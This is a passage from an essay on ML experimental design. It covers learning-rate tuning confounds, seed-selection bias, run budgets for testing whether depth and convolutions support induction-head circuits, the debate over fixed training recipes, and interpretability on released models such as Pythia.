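Melis and colleagues measured this effect by retraining their best models from new seeds. The validation perplexities on which those models had been selected were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds a consistent upward bias when people tune a language-model system on a benchmark and report the best version's score. Okpekpe and Orvieto reported each model's best accuracy over the rates they tried, so their scores probably have a small bias of this kind, but it could not explain a gap between 2 and 99 per cent.

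Rerunning the chosen learning rate with fresh seeds corrects its score but does not correct a poor choice. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends caution with this two-stage procedure because noise in the first stage can lead a researcher to choose an inferior setting. The second stage then scores that setting accurately, which understates what the model can do. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the resulting loss in performance by simulation, using 250 runs of every setting. The loss was noticeable when the simulated researcher used ten or fewer seeds to choose a setting, and it approached zero as the number of seeds grew.

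The choice of hyperparameters can even affect a ranking. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) used separate seeds for tuning and for ten final runs of each optimizer, then repeated the whole tuning process for two optimizers. The new seeds sometimes led to different settings, and the optimizers' ranking could change on individual problems. It hardly matters which of two neighbouring learning rates a researcher picks if they score about the same in the sweep, but if the best rate scores much better than the rates on either side, she should run more seeds at all three before choosing.

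### Counting the runs

With nine rates and three seeds per rate, the sweep takes $4 \times 9 \times 3 = 108$ runs for the four models. Twenty fresh seeds for each model add $4 \times 20 = 80$, making 188 runs per task and 376 for both tasks. Looking for induction heads in the final models and deleting them requires no further training.

The compute required depends mainly on the size of the models. Okpekpe and Orvieto's runs took between 10 minutes and 18 hours each, averaging just under 7 hours. The experiment would need about 2,600 GPU hours at 7 hours per run, or 63 GPU hours at 10 minutes per run.

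If that is too much, each possible saving weakens a particular claim:

| Saving | Runs saved | Claim lost |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the control task | 188 | Depth helps recall specifically, not learning in general |
| Omit the two-layer model with the convolution | 94 | The convolution reduces the benefit of a second layer |
| Try three rates instead of nine | 144 | Each model is near its best, and no failure is due to a missed rate |
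| Use 5 fresh seeds instead of 20 | 120 | A model succeeds reliably |
| Use no fresh seeds | 160 | The reported gap is free of selection bias |

Five successes from five fresh seeds are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. Twenty successes from twenty seeds would raise that lower bound to about 86 per cent.

Two other ways to save compute weaken the comparison less. She can try all nine rates with one seed and add two more seeds only at the best three, which takes 60 runs per task instead of 108. One unlucky seed may then rule out a good rate, and this risk is greater when runs either succeed or fail with little in between.

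The other saving uses the fact that poor tuning affects the four models in different directions. If $R$ is a model's tuning regret, in points of accuracy, and $I^*$ is the interaction with every model at its best, then

$$I = I^* + R_1 + R_2^c - R_2 - R_1^c$$

Poor tuning can inflate the interaction only if it affects the one-layer model without the convolution or the two-layer model with it. If she tunes these two and runs the others at a default rate, the measured interaction should be no larger than the true one, apart from noise. A large measured interaction would still support the prediction, although she could not give the exact size of the true one. This saves 54 runs on the recall task. It does not work for the control task, because the prediction there is that depth has little effect, and poor tuning could hide a larger effect.

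If the full budget is available, a one-layer model with the convolution on its queries is worth adding. This model should fail if the circuit explanation is right, but improve if convolutions simply make training easier. Its own sweep and fresh seeds would take 47 runs.

### From the outcome to the conclusion

Before she sees the final results, the researcher should decide what each outcome would mean. She needs to look for the circuit in both layers of all 20 final runs of the two-layer model without the convolution.

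| Outcome on the recall task | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The depth gap vanishes when each model uses its best rate | The original gap came from the training settings | Whether either model uses the circuit |
| The gap persists, but the two-layer models lack the circuit | Depth matters under this recipe, through some other mechanism | What that mechanism is |
| The gap persists and the circuit is present, but the convolution does not help | Depth matters, but the missing operation has not been shown to be the reason | Whether the explanation is wrong or training failed to use the convolution |
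| The gap persists, the circuit is present, and the convolution closes the gap | The one-layer model fell short mainly because its keys lacked the previous token | Whether one layer has a solution that training did not find |

Even after the last outcome, she has to run the deletion test on the trained two-layer models before she can credit the induction circuit with their lead. If the second layer helps as much on the control task as on recall, its benefit is probably general.

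### The case for one fixed recipe

Some researchers reject tuning each variant separately. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. They deliberately kept the hyperparameters the same, arguing that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. They add that if poor hyperparameters were the problem, the shared settings should have happened to suit a few of the changes.

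The argument from luck is weak because Narang and colleagues took the shared settings from T5, a model almost identical to their baseline, so the settings were likely to favour the baseline. Two of the changes did so much worse with the shared optimizer that they were given a different one, which suggests that the shared settings did not suit every design equally.

They also tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, by tuning it. Its early loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Of 25 configurations, only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265. This is some evidence that tuning would not have fixed most of the failed changes. However, the two better configurations cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarged the model, so they changed the architecture as well as the training.

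In their depth comparison, they used a fixed training recipe and varied the number of layers from 6 to 24 at a constant parameter count. They kept the total number of heads at 144 by giving deeper models fewer heads per layer. The final loss fell from 1.857 with 6 layers to 1.831 with 18, then rose to 1.843 with 24. With the recipe fixed, the rise could be an effect of depth, a poorly suited learning rate or chance.

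Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*. (This is a different Zhao from the one who led *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.) They tested 19 changes against a baseline with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, and one of these, HybridNorm, diverged with all three seeds at 3 billion parameters.

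Even the improvement that survived, an attention variant called Softpick, is less certain than it looks, because the correction treats a spread estimated from three baseline runs as exact. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to 0.10 when multiplied by the 19 changes tested.

Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each change separately would reintroduce the confound they wanted to remove. They are right if the question is whether an engineer can expect a benefit from adding a change to a standard recipe, but a circuit explanation concerns what the architecture lets the model compute.

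In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, sigmoid attention scored 16 points below the baseline on a set of 12 language tests. They trained both models at a learning rate of 0.0003. In the vision transformers of Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues, sigmoid attention sometimes needed a much lower learning rate than softmax attention. Language models may differ, but without a learning-rate sweep it is unclear whether the low score was due to sigmoid attention itself or to its training settings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retuning might also stabilize the models that diverged at the larger size.

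The same results are a good reason to measure behaviour as well as loss. The sigmoid model's validation loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, so comparing losses alone would have missed most of the damage.

### When retraining costs too much

This design requires a lot of compute for larger models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours, and still did not have enough compute for a full grid. It tuned on shorter runs and used results from small models to narrow the search for larger ones. This is a reasonable compromise if the researcher checks a few learning rates on either side of the chosen one at full model size and training length.

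A researcher who can run only one learning rate at a large scale should limit her claim to that rate and test the circuit explanation on small models, where she can run the full design.

Attribution is harder when nobody outside the company can retrain a released model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) considers the objection that most released models come without extra seeds or intermediate checkpoints. He replies that the problem is even worse, because companies and laboratories build models for their own purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. Researchers can still use open families such as OLMo 2 and Pythia, which has several seeds and many checkpoints.

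Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In all of them, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their layer varied from seed to seed. The correlation between the growth curves of two seeds averaged 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate highly, so these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. He also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions.

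Larger Pythia models formed the heads earlier and more strongly. This cannot show that depth was responsible, because the models differ in both depth and width, and a researcher who only downloads them can't find the best learning rate for each. Comparing more released models would not solve the problem if their training settings also varied with their architecture.

She can still intervene inside a released model. If deleting its induction heads removes its ability to continue repeated text, she can conclude that this model depends on them, without comparing architectures. To connect that finding to her small models, she has to show that they contain the same circuit. Trott suggests five ways circuits can correspond: they may do the same job, form at a similar point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar weights. He considers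 the first the minimum requirement. For the induction circuit, the interaction between heads also matters, because the small-model experiment tests whether the second layer needs information from an earlier head.
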